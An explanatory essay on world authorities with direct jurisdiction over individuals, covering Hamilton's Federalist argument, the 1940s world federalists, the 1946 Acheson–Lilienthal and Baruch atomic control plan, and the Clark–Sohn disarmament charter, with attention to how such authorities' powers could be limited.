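# World authorities that regulate individuals rather than states, and how their powers are limited

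## What it means to regulate individuals rather than states

Most international law binds states. A treaty against a weapon, for example, obliges the governments that sign it, and each one decides how to make its own people comply. Since the 1940s a minority of lawyers, scientists and politicians has argued for an authority above the state that would make rules for people and companies directly, and perhaps try and punish those who break them. Their usual reason is the danger of mass-destruction technology, meaning nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or anything else that lets a few people kill very many. Some recent proposals include advanced artificial intelligence. No world authority of this kind exists in full, but the European Commission, the UN Security Council and the International Criminal Court each have some of these powers.

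Lawyers call a body "supranational" when it can make binding decisions without every state consenting to each one. An intergovernmental body is weaker, because states act jointly through it and it binds only states, usually with their consent. Anyone who proposes a supranational body has to answer the old worry that a body with power over every laboratory in the world could also oppress everyone.

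### One laboratory under two kinds of rule

Under state-mediated regulation, an international rule binds states, and each state must then bind its own people. For example, Article IV of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention obliges every member state to prohibit and prevent the making of biological weapons on its territory. Suppose a private laboratory in a member state makes a forbidden pathogen. If the country has a statute against this, its police and courts deal with the laboratory's director. If it has no statute, or its police ignore the violation, the other members can complain about the country to the UN Security Council, but the convention gives them no case against the director.

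Direct jurisdiction is the power to make rules for, judge or punish persons and companies without a state in between. Under direct jurisdiction, the authority's own rule forbids the director from making the pathogen. If the authority has the full set of powers, its inspectors can enter the building and its court can try the director, whatever the national parliament has done.

Traditional international law leaves little room for regulating individuals directly. An essay in the Virginia Quarterly Review explained that states are the "subjects" of international law and the individual only its "object". A person with a grievance must go to a government or a national court. People kept trying to bring their own suits to the World Court at The Hague, apparently unaware that it could not hear them.

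### Hamilton's argument: courts or armies

Alexander Hamilton made the classic case for governing individuals directly in December 1787, in newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the new Constitution. He wrote under the shared pen name Publius. The Articles of Confederation had joined the thirteen American states in a loose league whose Congress could ask them for money and soldiers but could not raise either from citizens.

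In *The Federalist 15*, Hamilton traced the American Confederation's failure to one design fault: it legislated for states "in their corporate or collective capacities" instead of for the people in them. He argued that a law without a penalty is only advice, and that a penalty can come through either courts and their officers or military force. Courts work on people, because an officer can arrest a person and a judge can jail one. A court may also pass sentence on a state, but only an army can carry the sentence out, so in a league that governs states every breach of the law leads toward war.

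Hamilton's next essay, *The Federalist 16*, described two ways such a league could end. In the violent way, the union sends troops against a large state, which finds allies among its neighbours or abroad, and the first such war probably ends the union. Hamilton thought the quiet way more natural. States that have paid their share see others default but don't want to fight them, so they stop paying too, until "the guilt of all would thus become the security of all". Nobody can be certain which states deserve punishment, because a state that is unwilling to pay can always claim that it is unable to. Hamilton's remedy was a union that would "carry its agency to the persons of the citizens" through ordinary courts and magistrates.

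Hamilton himself raised the objection that a hostile state could still obstruct the union's officers, and that the dispute would then come down to force after all. He answered that a state can defeat a rule that needs its help by doing nothing or by only appearing to comply, but has to act openly to block a rule that applies to people directly. In the laboratory case, a reluctant government under a treaty can leave its statute in committee for years and blame the legislative schedule. Under direct jurisdiction, it would have to post guards at the gate and turn the inspectors away, which everyone would recognize as defiance.

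Hamilton's argument has limits beyond America in 1787. His choice between courts and armies is too stark, since the European Union's highest court can order a member state to pay a penalty for ignoring its judgments without an army to enforce the order. He also relied on conditions that the world as a whole lacks. He expected state judges to strike down a legislature's defiance as unconstitutional, and he expected citizens to side with the union against their own state's leaders when those leaders broke the law. A world authority would at first have no such judges or citizens to deter states from defying it openly.

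### The world federalists take it up

Clarence Streit, an American newspaper correspondent who watched the League of Nations fail in Geneva in the 1930s, applied Hamilton's argument to international politics. In *Union Now*, Streit (1939) used "league" for a government of governments and "union" for a government of people. He illustrated the difference with a hypothetical country of 20 million in which 60 percent vote for a government that breaks league law. The league cannot coerce the 12 million who voted for that government without also punishing the 8 million who voted against it, and the punishment gives those 8 million a reason to rally to their government.

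Streit also had a real case, Italy's invasion of Ethiopia. Italy prepared for it in plain view for nine months, and the League tried only to reconcile the two countries, because nobody can arrest a nation on suspicion. Once the war had begun, the League condemned Italy and imposed economic sanctions, but seven months after the condemnation the war was still going on. This failure fits Hamilton's prediction well, but one case of half-hearted sanctions doesn't prove Streit's broader conclusion, which was roughly that no league can enforce anything.

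Streit wanted a union of about fifteen democracies, but the atomic bomb turned a larger public toward a federation of the whole world. Emery Reves's polemic against national sovereignty, *The Anatomy of Peace*, became a great success only after Hiroshima, as The Spectator noted in *The Scapegoat* (1947). In an address at Luxembourg in September 1948, Reves rejected any "treaty arrangement between sovereign states" as a step toward world federation. Joseph Baratta, the movement's historian, writes in *The Politics of World Federation* (2004) that federalists thought the United Nations Charter repeated the fault Hamilton had criticized in the Articles of Confederation in 1787.

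In August 1947, more than 400 people from over 20 countries met at Montreux in Switzerland, according to Democracy Without Borders' *The Montreux Declaration for federal world government revisited* (2022). The World Federalist Movement's *Montreux Declaration* (1947) listed six principles for a world government. The third was enforcement of world law "directly on the individual whoever or wherever he may be". The fifth gave the world government ownership and control of atomic development and of other discoveries "capable of mass destruction". The declaration also called for a supranational army and independent taxes.

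The American branch was briefly a mass movement. Five groups merged in February 1947 as the United World Federalists, whose full name included the goal of a world government "With Limited Powers Adequate To Prevent War". In *The United World Federalists*, Yoder reports that membership grew from about 18,000 at the merger to 45,000 in 1949, then fell from some 40,000 in 1951 to 17,000 within five years. Yoder blames the nationalism of the McCarthy years and the group's leaders, who responded to accusations of communism by advertising their own anti-communism and stopped making the case for federation.

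The movement also faced intellectual objections. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. argued that American unity owed less to the Constitution than to the Civil War. Others added that a federation first needs a sense of community, which the former colonies had and the world did not. Alan Cranston, president of the United World Federalists in 1950, replied that people set up governments because they must live together and find it hard to do so peacefully. Cranston gave a reason why people might want a government over strangers, but he didn't explain why the strangers would obey it.

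Schlesinger's point is harder to answer. The United States had law that applied to individuals, and it still fought a war between its states. Hamilton partly conceded this in 1787, when he wrote that no form of government can always avoid or control the "mortal feuds" that sweep through a whole nation. Direct jurisdiction over individuals therefore probably reduces the need for force in ordinary cases, where a government is lazy or embarrassed. It helps least when a powerful state shelters a laboratory it regards as its own.

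### Three powers that can come apart

Hamilton wanted the union to have every means of carrying out its powers that a state government had. A supranational authority need not have them all. Many designs grant it one or two of three separate powers over individuals and leave the rest to states.

The power to make rules lets an authority prohibit a person, such as a laboratory's director, from doing something without a national statute. The power to judge lets it decide whether the director broke the rule and set a penalty. The power to enforce lets it enter the building, seize samples, arrest the director and collect the fine. An authority that makes rules but can't enforce them depends on national police. The International Criminal Court, for example, judges individuals, but only states can arrest them. If an authority has inspectors but no court, it can close the laboratory but must hand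 the director to someone else for trial.

By "world law", federalists have usually meant law that a global legislature makes and that global courts and police enforce on individuals. *World Peace Through Law* (Ranney, 2012) describes that version and then proposes a milder one with no global legislature. States would submit their disputes to compulsory mediation, arbitration and judgment, and an international police force would enforce the results. Ranney leaves open who could deploy the force and admits that the question is difficult. Proposals tend to be vague about enforcement, which is also the power that can do a person the most harm.

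### Why mass-destruction technology revives the idea

The federalists of the 1940s mainly feared war between states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, Albert Einstein argued in 1946 that technology had shrunk the planet and made nations vulnerable to each other's weapons, so a world government should settle their conflicts and hold all offensive arms. Federalists wanted law to apply to individuals because, unlike law over states, it could be enforced without a war. When a small group can use a dangerous technology, individuals are also the main danger that the law has to address.

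Deterrence that works against governments may fail against individuals. A government that considers a nuclear attack has cities to lose and usually wants to survive. A dozen people with a pathogen may have no territory and may not care whether they survive, and others may not know who they are until the outbreak has begun. Retaliating against the country they worked in would kill people who had nothing to do with the attack. Streit's complaint about sanctions applies here too, and the harm would be far worse.

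When regulation works through states, the world is only as safe as its least careful state, at least for a weapon that spreads. As a rough illustration, if 190 states each had a 99 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe on their own territory, and the chances were independent, the probability that all of them succeeded would be about 15 percent. At 99.9 percent each, it would be about 83 percent. The real risk is lower in one respect, because most countries have few laboratories that could make such a weapon. But a group that wants to avoid the rules can move to where they are weakest, so an average over today's laboratories would understate the risk.

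None of this shows that a single authority would do better. Its inspectors could also be lazy or corrupt, and a mistake in its rules would apply everywhere at once. Hamilton's courts punish people after the offence, which is little use when the first offence may kill millions. The authority would therefore need licences and inspections before anything happens, and on some accounts much more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has gone furthest, with a case for monitoring and intercepting individuals before they act, but the earlier an authority may step in, the more innocent people it affects.

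### What could limit such an authority

Immanuel Kant warned in the 1790s that a single power over all nations would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. Hamilton worried less about his own, much smaller union. According to the University of Louisville's *On the Defects in the Articles of Confederation*, he saw little in a government of limited purposes to tempt a tyrant, and in *The Federalist 17* he expected the states to encroach on the union rather than the reverse.

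*World Government*, a 1948 article in the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, proposed a world authority with even fewer powers than the American federal government had in 1787. It also acknowledged that court rulings and amendments had since made that government practically as powerful as those of France or Great Britain. Baratta, who is sympathetic to the cause, concedes that most federations drift toward unitary states. A short list of powers on paper evidently does not prevent such scope creep, the gradual use of a power for purposes beyond those for which its founders granted it.

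Federalists also disagreed over whether a short list of powers was desirable. Grenville Clark, the lawyer who later co-wrote the Clark–Sohn plan for a disarmed world, thought that nations would delegate only the minimum needed for peace. Giuseppe Antonio Borgese and his colleagues in Chicago answered that a government with only security powers would be a world police state, and that it had to be able to pursue justice as well. Borgese had a point about that danger, but his remedy was to give the authority control over trade, money and migration, which would have made it much more powerful.

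The limits that designers have proposed, or that existing bodies have, fall under eight headings:

- Enumerated powers: a closed list of what the authority may do, with everything else left to states or people.
- Preserved state sovereignty: states keep their own governments, laws and police for all matters off the list.
- Electoral accountability: voters, directly or through the governments they elect, can replace those who run the authority.
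- Separation of powers: different bodies make the rules, enforce them and judge cases, and can check one another.
- Judicial review: a court can annul the authority's acts when they exceed its powers or violate rights.
- Individual rights: a person can invoke protections, such as a fair trial, against the authority itself.
- Caps on money and force: a fixed ceiling on the budget, the staff or the number of troops.
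- The right to leave: a state can withdraw, though a state that leaves also reopens the gap that the authority was meant to close.

An authority's name is a poor guide to its powers. A "world government" may have no way to arrest anyone, while a regulatory agency may be able to fine a company into bankruptcy. Four questions help distinguish the designs. Does the authority bind only states, or also laboratories and their directors? What does it forbid, and who can add prohibitions? Who can search, fine, arrest or jail a person? Who can stop the authority if it errs or abuses its power?

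## The 1946 plan for an international atomic authority

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb and license the rest of the atomic industry. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the United Nations and offered to give up the American bombs once the system worked. The plan never took effect, but delegates argued over it for two years, so its terms were worked out in unusual detail.

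The debate took place in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly had set up in January 1946 with one delegate from each Security Council member and one from Canada. To prepare the American position, a State Department committee led by Under Secretary Dean Acheson had asked five consultants for ideas. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, which also included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and executives of Monsanto, General Electric and a Bell telephone company. Their March 1946 report became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

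### Why the consultants gave up on inspection alone

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and three colleagues (1946) rejected the idea most people had at the time, that nations would keep their atomic industries, promise not to build bombs and admit inspectors. They had started with this idea, but after several weeks all five were against it.

The consultants' main reason was that peaceful and military production share most of their steps. A reactor that makes plutonium for power stations can also make it for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what the owner intended to do with it. The consultants expected nations to suspect each other anyway, and thought this suspicion would itself tempt a nation to start a secret programme.

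By one estimate, inspecting a single diffusion plant, a factory that enriches uranium, would take 300 inspectors. They would question people of any rank, keep track of where scientists and probably students worked, and see industrial secrets. Barnard and colleagues thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that good scientists would take the job, since a search for bad faith offered a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Without good scientists, the inspectors would fall behind the field and could not look for new kinds of factory they did not know about.

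Later events have partly contradicted the consultants. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects industries that remain under national control, which is close to the arrangement the consultants called hopeless. Its inspectors missed a large secret enrichment programme in Iraq before 1991, but in 1992 they found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. Inspection alone therefore does some good, but it gives much less assurance than the consultants wanted.

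### The line between dangerous and safe work

The alternative depended on the fact that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, so whoever controls uranium controls atomic energy. Thorium, a somewhat more abundant metal, can also yield bomb material, but only with a fairly large amount of uranium to start the process. The consultants conceded that control would be far harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

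The Acheson-Lilienthal Report called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, or turning these into a weapon. Only the authority would be allowed to do this work. Nations and private groups could do most other atomic work.

| Activity | Who could do it |
| --- | --- |
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The authority only |
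| Enriching uranium | The authority only |
| Making plutonium in reactors and extracting it | The authority only |
| Research on atomic explosives | The authority only |
| Power reactors that burn denatured fuel | Nations and private groups, with a licence and regular visits |
| Small research reactors | Nations and private groups, with a licence and light inspection |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Anyone, with no limits on safety grounds |

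Much of the lower half of the table relied on denaturing, or mixing bomb material with other isotopes so that it still works in a reactor but not readily in a bomb. A country could reverse the process, but only with a complex plant and skilled engineers. The consultants guessed that a country that diverted the fuel of one licensed power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs. But in his speech of 14 June, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure.

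The authority would have become a very large electricity producer. Licensed power reactors needed fuel from the dangerous plants, which only the authority could run, and those plants would generate about as much power as the licensed reactors. About half of all atomic power would therefore have been an international monopoly.

The consultants also expected the line between dangerous and safe to move as science advanced. They wrote that nobody knew how to reproduce on earth the reactions between light nuclei that power the sun. In November 1952 the United States reproduced such reactions for an instant by exploding a hydrogen bomb. The old line would still have worked, because a hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off. But the next discovery might have required a different line, so somebody had to have the power to change it.

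### How a monopoly makes cheating easier to recognize

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that only the international authority be allowed to mine uranium, so that the existence of any other mine would prove a violation. If nations could also mine uranium for peaceful use, an inspector who found a mine would have to follow the ore through the refinery and the reactor to see whether any was diverted. Under the report's principle, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". The report applied this principle equally to unauthorized reactors and enrichment plants, and treated the seizure of one of the authority's own plants as the clearest warning.

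A monopoly would also reduce the number of inspectors needed. The authority's staff would know its plants from running them, and the consultants planned large-scale inspection only for raw materials. Scientists who would refuse to work as auditors might happily join the world's leading atomic laboratory. They would then visit national laboratories as colleagues and notice if something was wrong.

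Even with a clear rule, the authority would have to detect secret violations. The consultants thought that the whole effort, from mine to bomb, was too vast to hide. The delegates to the UN Atomic Energy Commission were more cautious. Their *Report to the Security Council* (1946) found that mines, reactors and enrichment plants have features that help reveal them, but that secret refineries are harder to detect and secret manufacture of the bomb itself is almost impossible to detect. Controls therefore had to prevent anyone from accumulating nuclear fuel without permission. This approach suits a technology that needs a rare ingredient and large plants. Some recent AI proposals modelled on Baruch's treat advanced computer chips as a similar bottleneck, but growing a pathogen in a laboratory may not involve one.

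### What Baruch added

Baruch kept the consultants' authority and added punishment. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties for five violations:

1. Possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally.
2. Illegally possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb.
3. Seizing a plant or other property that the authority owned or licensed.
4. Wilfully interfering with the authority's activities.
5. Creating or running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms.

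Baruch said that the United Nations could prescribe "individual responsibility and punishment" on the principles of Nuremberg, where the Allies were then trying Nazi leaders. On that model, an engineer who ran a forbidden reactor on his government's orders could himself be punished. Baruch did not say which court would try the engineer or who would arrest him. Nuremberg was a poor guide to either question, because the Allies had occupied Germany and already held nearly all the defendants.

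The UN Charter allowed the Security Council to punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed, so each of them could use its veto to protect itself and its friends. Baruch wanted to remove that protection from states that broke their promise not to develop or use atomic energy for destruction.

He defended this by arguing that other governments would have little time to respond. A country starting from nothing might need several years to produce a bomb. But once the authority had built plants in many countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had given a compatible estimate that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to produce enough weapons to influence a war. Both estimates were based on very few atomic projects, but either leaves other governments only months to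 notice, agree and act.

Abolishing the veto would not have answered Hamilton's objection to punishing states. If the Security Council had outvoted the Soviet Union and ordered its punishment, other states would have had to fight it to enforce the order. H. V. Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, distinguished this kind of punishment from milder penalties that the authority could impose itself. In a memorandum that the UN Atomic Energy Commission printed with its report, he suggested that the authority could suspend or cancel licences, impose fines and withhold the industrial benefits of atomic energy. Regulators ordinarily use such penalties, and they need no Security Council vote. They would work on an operator that wanted to stay in business but would probably do little to deter one that wanted a bomb.

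### Limits on the authority

Baruch wanted the authority's charter to define its "functions, responsibilities, powers, and limitations". The consultants had asked that the charter list the clearly dangerous and clearly safe activities as far as possible, and warned against giving the authority more exclusive work than security required.

Such a list had a weakness, because the consultants did not settle whether changing it would need the approval of the nations, of a UN body such as the Security Council, or only of the authority. An American memorandum of that summer was closer to the last option. It gave the authority the power to adjust the line as knowledge grew, and to issue rules and regulations within the treaty. An authority that can declare new activities dangerous, and then take them over, can enlarge its own monopoly. The memorandum said that powers "free from review" were not intended,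 but it left for later which decisions would be final and who would review the others.

The spread of plants and stockpiles among countries was a more physical limit. In 1946 all the big American plants were in the United States, and other nations had only American good intentions to rely on. The consultants wanted the charter to distribute the authority's plants so that no country gained an advantage. If one government seized the plants on its territory, its rivals would have similar plants on theirs. The authority would have had at most a token military guard, so it could not have conquered anyone. The drawback was that the arrangement would have put plants capable of making bomb material into countries that had none.

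Baruch also promised "as little interference as may be" with existing economic plans and with private, corporate and state relationships. The delegates repeated the promise and loosened the American design a little by deciding that the authority need not own mines or ore in the ground. They added that its rules should not hinder pure research or the publication of results, provided there was no dangerous use. These promises were vague and hard to reconcile with a monopoly over half of atomic power. The consultants partly addressed this conflict by suggesting that the authority could hand over its electricity at the plant and let each country decide how to distribute it.

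The consultants had in mind a UN body that would oversee the authority roughly as congressional committees oversee American agencies. The Americans later proposed that the authority report frequently to governments, and that accredited national representatives have the right to inspect its plants and records. Citizens would have had no vote on who ran the authority, except indirectly where they elected their own governments.

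### Inspectors and warrants

The conflict between effectiveness and liberty was sharpest over the powers of inspectors. In its first report, the UN Commission asked that inspectors be able to enter every participating country "unhindered by national or local authorities". The Commission's delegates also noted that the authority's rights to move about and to survey from the air needed to be carefully defined to prevent misuse.

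They worked on that definition in 1947. The UN's *Rights of and limitations on the international agency* (1947), a committee paper, covered inspections, surveys and explorations. The Commission adopted its second report in September, with the Soviet Union voting against and Poland abstaining, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United Nations Atomic Energy News* (1947).

The second report treated the inspection of declared mines and plants separately from the search for secret ones. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) lists passages on searching private or restricted places for secret work, including passages on warrants, the courts, bodies or officials that would issue them, and special consent by nations. Military reservations were not exempt. The rules also covered aerial surveys, including flights over suspected areas.

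The warrant was the plan's most important protection for an ordinary person, because someone other than the inspector would have to approve the search. The strength of that protection depended on who approved it. A national judge might shield citizens from the authority, but a government that wanted to cheat could tell the judge to refuse. An international judge would be harder for the government to control, but citizens would then depend on that judge's independence from the authority.

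### The Soviet objections and the replies

The UN Commission adopted its first report on 30 December 1946 by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet delegate had refused to discuss the draft. The Polish delegate saw no benefit in any report until the permanent members of the Security Council agreed on principles.

The dispute over whether a ban or a system of control should come first began within days of Baruch's speech. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a convention that banned the production, storage and use of atomic weapons and required states to destroy all stocks within three months. Violations would be grave international crimes, but the convention would regulate individuals through their states, each of which would have six months to pass its own law punishing violations. At the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting*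 (1948), Gromyko still insisted that the ban had to come first, arguing that control made no sense until nations had agreed what it was for.

The majority replied that a ban alone would rest on promises, and that only a treaty with inspection and control could protect states that kept their word. Gromyko answered that people could object to any treaty because states might cheat. That is true, but cheating on a ban on atomic weapons is more dangerous than cheating on most treaties, because these weapons can destroy a city.

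His argument about the order of events was stronger. Acheson's committee had told the secretary of state that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the authority began work. The American government would choose a later stage for that, in light of its own security. Baruch likewise offered to stop only after an adequate system was in operation. The American sequence would have opened Soviet territory to uranium surveys while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet sequence would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

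Gromyko told the Security Council in March 1947 that such broad control would mean unlimited interference in the economic life of other countries. Baruch had already dismissed "narrow sovereignty" as a new name for isolation. The UN Commission's majority reasoned that atomic energy was not essentially a domestic matter, because its consequences crossed borders. That justifies some international control but does not show that an international body should run power plants inside a planned economy. The consultants themselves had listed disposing of so much power as a difficult problem.

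Gromyko's third complaint was that a hostile majority would run the authority. He called it an "international trust" for producing atomic energy, controlled by the United States and commanded by American financial and industrial monopolies. Part of this was propaganda, since the plan called for international staff and would have taken the most valuable plants out of American hands. Evatt also argued that the authority would do administrative work in a defined and limited field. But ten governments had just voted for the American approach, and none had voted against it. The veto was the Soviet Union's main protection in the United Nations, and Baruch was asking it to give up the veto in the field that mattered most.

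The Soviet Union changed its position in June 1947, when it proposed an international commission that would inspect mines and plants, account for materials and investigate suspected violations. The commission would have worked within the framework of the Security Council and made recommendations to governments. Nations would still have kept their own plants, an arrangement that the American consultants had rejected in March 1946. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution supporting the majority's plan in June 1948 and tested its own bomb in August 1949. Six European states later accepted some of the same powers on a regional scale in Euratom, the atomic energy community they founded by treaty in 1957.

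### Whom the limits protected

Most of the limits protected states. The balance of plants guarded each country against its rivals, and governments and the United Nations had the right to inspect the authority. Licences would presumably have gone through nations, because the consultants did not want the authority to deal directly with private groups. A physicist who wanted a research reactor might therefore have had to rely on her government to arrange the licence and fuel, even though the ban applied to private people as well as nations.

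The plan also gave private people some protection. The consultants expected the authority to compensate individuals as well as nations for the ore it took over. The promise of little interference protected companies, the freedom to publish protected scientists, and the warrant requirement protected anyone whose premises an inspector wanted to search.

The delegates gave much less protection to a person whom the authority accused of a crime. They recommended punishment for "persons" as well as nations, and wanted the process to be "swift and certain". But their recommendations included no court, right to a lawyer or appeal, and allowed "judicial or other processes", which might not have included a trial. They also wanted nobody to have a legal right, "by veto or otherwise", to protect a wilful violator from the consequences. The drafting committee could not agree on those words, which, taken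 literally, would have ruled out pardons and official immunity.

Lawyers could have filled some of these gaps when they wrote the treaty, but the gaps also reflect whom the drafters had in mind. In 1946 only a government could build a bomb, and when Baruch described the seizure of a plant he spoke of a "malevolent nation". The individuals facing the authority would mostly have been officials and engineers whose governments could speak for them. If a small group could build the weapon, the authority would have to search and accuse many more private people, some of whom could expect no help from their governments.

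## The Clark–Sohn plan for a disarmed world under law

*World Peace through World Law* (1958, with later editions in 1960 and 1966), by the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, redrafted the whole UN Charter to abolish national armies and replace them with a single international force. Its laws against weapons would have applied directly to individuals, including heads of government. The atomic negotiators of 1946 had also wanted to punish individuals but never designed a court to try them, whereas Clark and Sohn wrote out provisions for courts, search warrants and appeals article by article.

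Clark was a New York lawyer who had advised Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war. *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) reports that in 1944 Stimson told Clark to go home and "figure out a way to stop the next war and all future wars". Sohn, a generation younger, taught at Harvard and was a UN legal officer. *World Peace Through World Law by Grenville Clark and Louis B. Sohn* (Bingham, 1959), a favourable review, reports that their draft sets each new article beside the one it would replace. Seven annexes follow, on subjects such as disarmament, the peace force and a bill of rights.

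### Who would make and carry out the law

The Clark–Sohn plan would turn the UN General Assembly into a legislature for matters of war and weapons. National legislatures would choose its members at first. Voters would later elect at least half of them, and eventually all. The members would vote as individuals, whereas delegates to the present Assembly follow their governments' instructions.

An Executive Council of 17 would replace the Security Council. China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States would each have a permanent seat, the next eight most populous countries would rotate through four seats, and the rest of the world would have nine. An important decision would need 12 votes, including a majority of the eight members from large countries and of the other nine. No country could block such a decision alone, but any four of the eight large-country members could block it together.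 The Assembly could dismiss the whole Council by a vote of no confidence.

Disarmament would begin with a census of weapons. Every nation would then cut its forces and arms by a tenth of the original total each year for ten years, until it had only lightly armed police. Equal percentages would keep the balance between rivals roughly constant. Inspectors would check each cut, and their job would become harder towards the end. If a country declared 1,000 warheads and hid another 20, the hidden ones would add 2 percent to its arsenal at the start and 20 percent after nine years, and after the tenth year they might be the only warheads any nation had.

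Nations that gave up their armies would need another way to settle disputes. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states that agree to appear, but Clark and Sohn would give it compulsory jurisdiction over legal disputes that endangered peace. For political disputes, they proposed a conciliation board of five and a World Equity Tribunal of 15 members, whom the Assembly would elect for life. According to Baratta's *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, the tribunal's recommendations would become binding if four-fifths of the Assembly approved them, and the UN could enforce them with economic and finally military sanctions.

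### A hidden weapon, from the search to the appeal

If a chemist hides a crate of nerve-gas shells in a rented warehouse in the eleventh year, she violates the ban whether she is acting on her own or on a minister's orders, because the ban applies to individuals as well as governments.

The UN's inspectors could routinely visit declared arms factories and bases. To search an undeclared site such as a private warehouse, the head of the inspection service would have to show a regional UN court reasonable cause for suspicion and get its authorization. This settles a question that the 1946 negotiators had struggled with, because the approval would come from an international judge whom the chemist's government could not instruct.

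If the inspectors found the shells, a UN attorney-general would bring the charge. Clark and Sohn allowed the UN a civil police force of at most 10,000 to help with investigations and arrests. That was about one officer for every 300,000 people in 1960, so national police would have had to make most of the arrests. A regional UN court would try the chemist, and she could appeal to the International Court of Justice. If the evidence showed that her prime minister had ordered the shells hidden, the prime minister could stand trial too. Baratta remarks that this sounds radical but happens in every well-organized state.

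The hardest case is one in which the government refuses to hand over either of them. The UN could then impose sanctions and, if those failed, send its own force. Drawing on Clark and Sohn's work, Lopez-Claros and colleagues list rules for such a force. Under one of them, the troops could occupy an illegal installation but not destroy it, unless destroying it was absolutely essential to stop the violation.

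Hamilton had worried that a defiant state would turn law enforcement into war. Clark and Sohn proposed to prevent this by leaving states without armies. This would probably have worked once disarmament was complete. During the ten years of disarmament, however, a large country could still have resisted, and the UN's own force would have been new.

### The limits and their figures

Clark and Sohn listed the Assembly's binding powers, nearly all of which concerned disarmament, the prevention of war and funding for both. On other subjects, the Assembly could only make recommendations. The draft reserved to nations or their peoples every power that it did not delegate by express language or clear implication, though judges could have interpreted "clear implication" broadly. The plan was slightly wider than its reputation suggests, because one annex set up a World Development Authority to help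 poor countries.

The bill of rights protected people against the UN but not against their own governments. It guaranteed the accused a fair trial and banned unreasonable searches, retroactive laws, a second trial for the same offence and the death penalty. It also barred the UN from restricting speech, religion or assembly. The chemist would therefore have had far more protection than anyone accused under the 1946 plan.

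Seats in the Assembly depended on population, but the largest countries got fewer than their proportional share. The distribution on 1960 figures was as follows.

| Group of nations, by population | Seats for each | Seats for the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 largest | 30 | 120 |
| Next 8 | 15 | 120 |
| Next 20 | 6 | 120 |
| Next 30 | 4 | 120 |
| Next 34 | 2 | 68 |
| 3 smallest | 1 | 3 |
| Territories not yet independent | | 17 |
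| Total | | 568 |

India, with some 430 million people, would have had 30 seats, or one for about every 14 million. Iceland, with about 176,000, would have had one. An Icelander's vote would therefore have weighed some 80 times as much as an Indian's, compared with about 2,400 times under the existing rule of one vote for each country.

The 12 largest nations had 71 percent of the member nations' people but only 42 percent of the seats. The other 87, with 29 percent of the people, had a majority of 311 seats. Important questions required larger majorities, which offset this advantage. If all 568 members voted, a four-fifths majority would need 455 votes. The four largest nations, with 120 seats between them, could block such a vote together but not alone.

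Clark and Sohn also capped the UN's annual income at 2 percent of gross world product, and the amount raised from any one nation's people at 2.5 percent of that nation's product. To favour poor countries, each nation would deduct an amount per inhabitant from its product before its share was calculated. The Assembly would set this deduction at 50 to 90 percent of the average output per head in the ten poorest countries. If that average was $100 and the Assembly chose 90 percent, the deduction would be $90, so a country producing $100 a head would pay on $10 and one producing $2,000 would pay on $1,910.

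The cap on income was fairly loose. Two percent of world output in 2018 would have been about $1.7 trillion, nearly as much as all the world's governments spent on their armed forces that year. Such a cap would stop the UN from taking over the world economy, but it would still allow an authority much larger than its task required.

Clark and Sohn were stricter about soldiers. The standing force would have 200,000 to 600,000 professional volunteers, and a reserve would have 600,000 to 1.2 million members. No country could supply more than 3 percent of the force, so at least 34 countries would have to take part. Nationals of the 12 most populous countries could not join the top command, and the UN could not station troops in those countries. Sohn later suggested bases on islands such as Iceland, Malta, Zanzibar and Ceylon. The force would normally have no nuclear weapons, but a separate UN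 nuclear authority would keep some that the Assembly could release if someone else used a nuclear weapon or was about to.

The International Court of Justice could have reviewed the Assembly's laws to decide whether they exceeded the Charter. But the Assembly would also have elected the judges and the Executive Council and controlled the budget, an arrangement closer to parliamentary government than to the American separation of powers. Life terms would have been the judges' main protection, though a stable majority in the Assembly could still have filled the court with sympathetic judges over time.

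Clark and Sohn deliberately gave nations no right to withdraw from the new Charter once they had ratified it, and even a nation that stayed outside would have had to disarm. They had little choice, since one armed country in a disarmed world could threaten all the rest. But anyone who came to think the authority oppressive would have had to oppose it through votes and lawsuits, with no national army to fall back on.

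### The Chicago draft

In 1948, ten years before Clark and Sohn's book, Giuseppe Antonio Borgese's group of professors, led by University of Chicago chancellor Robert Hutchins, put its demand for justice as well as security into a *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution*. The draft gave the world government the economic powers that Borgese wanted and the power to tax. It also declared earth, water, air and energy the common property of the human race.

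The Chicago group also chose different limits. Voters everywhere would elect a convention, with one delegate for each million people, and the convention would choose a president and a legislative council of 99. The world government would have a broad task, but an official called the Tribune of the People would defend individuals and minorities against it and against the states. Clark and Sohn proposed no such official and relied instead on the narrowness of their authority's task.

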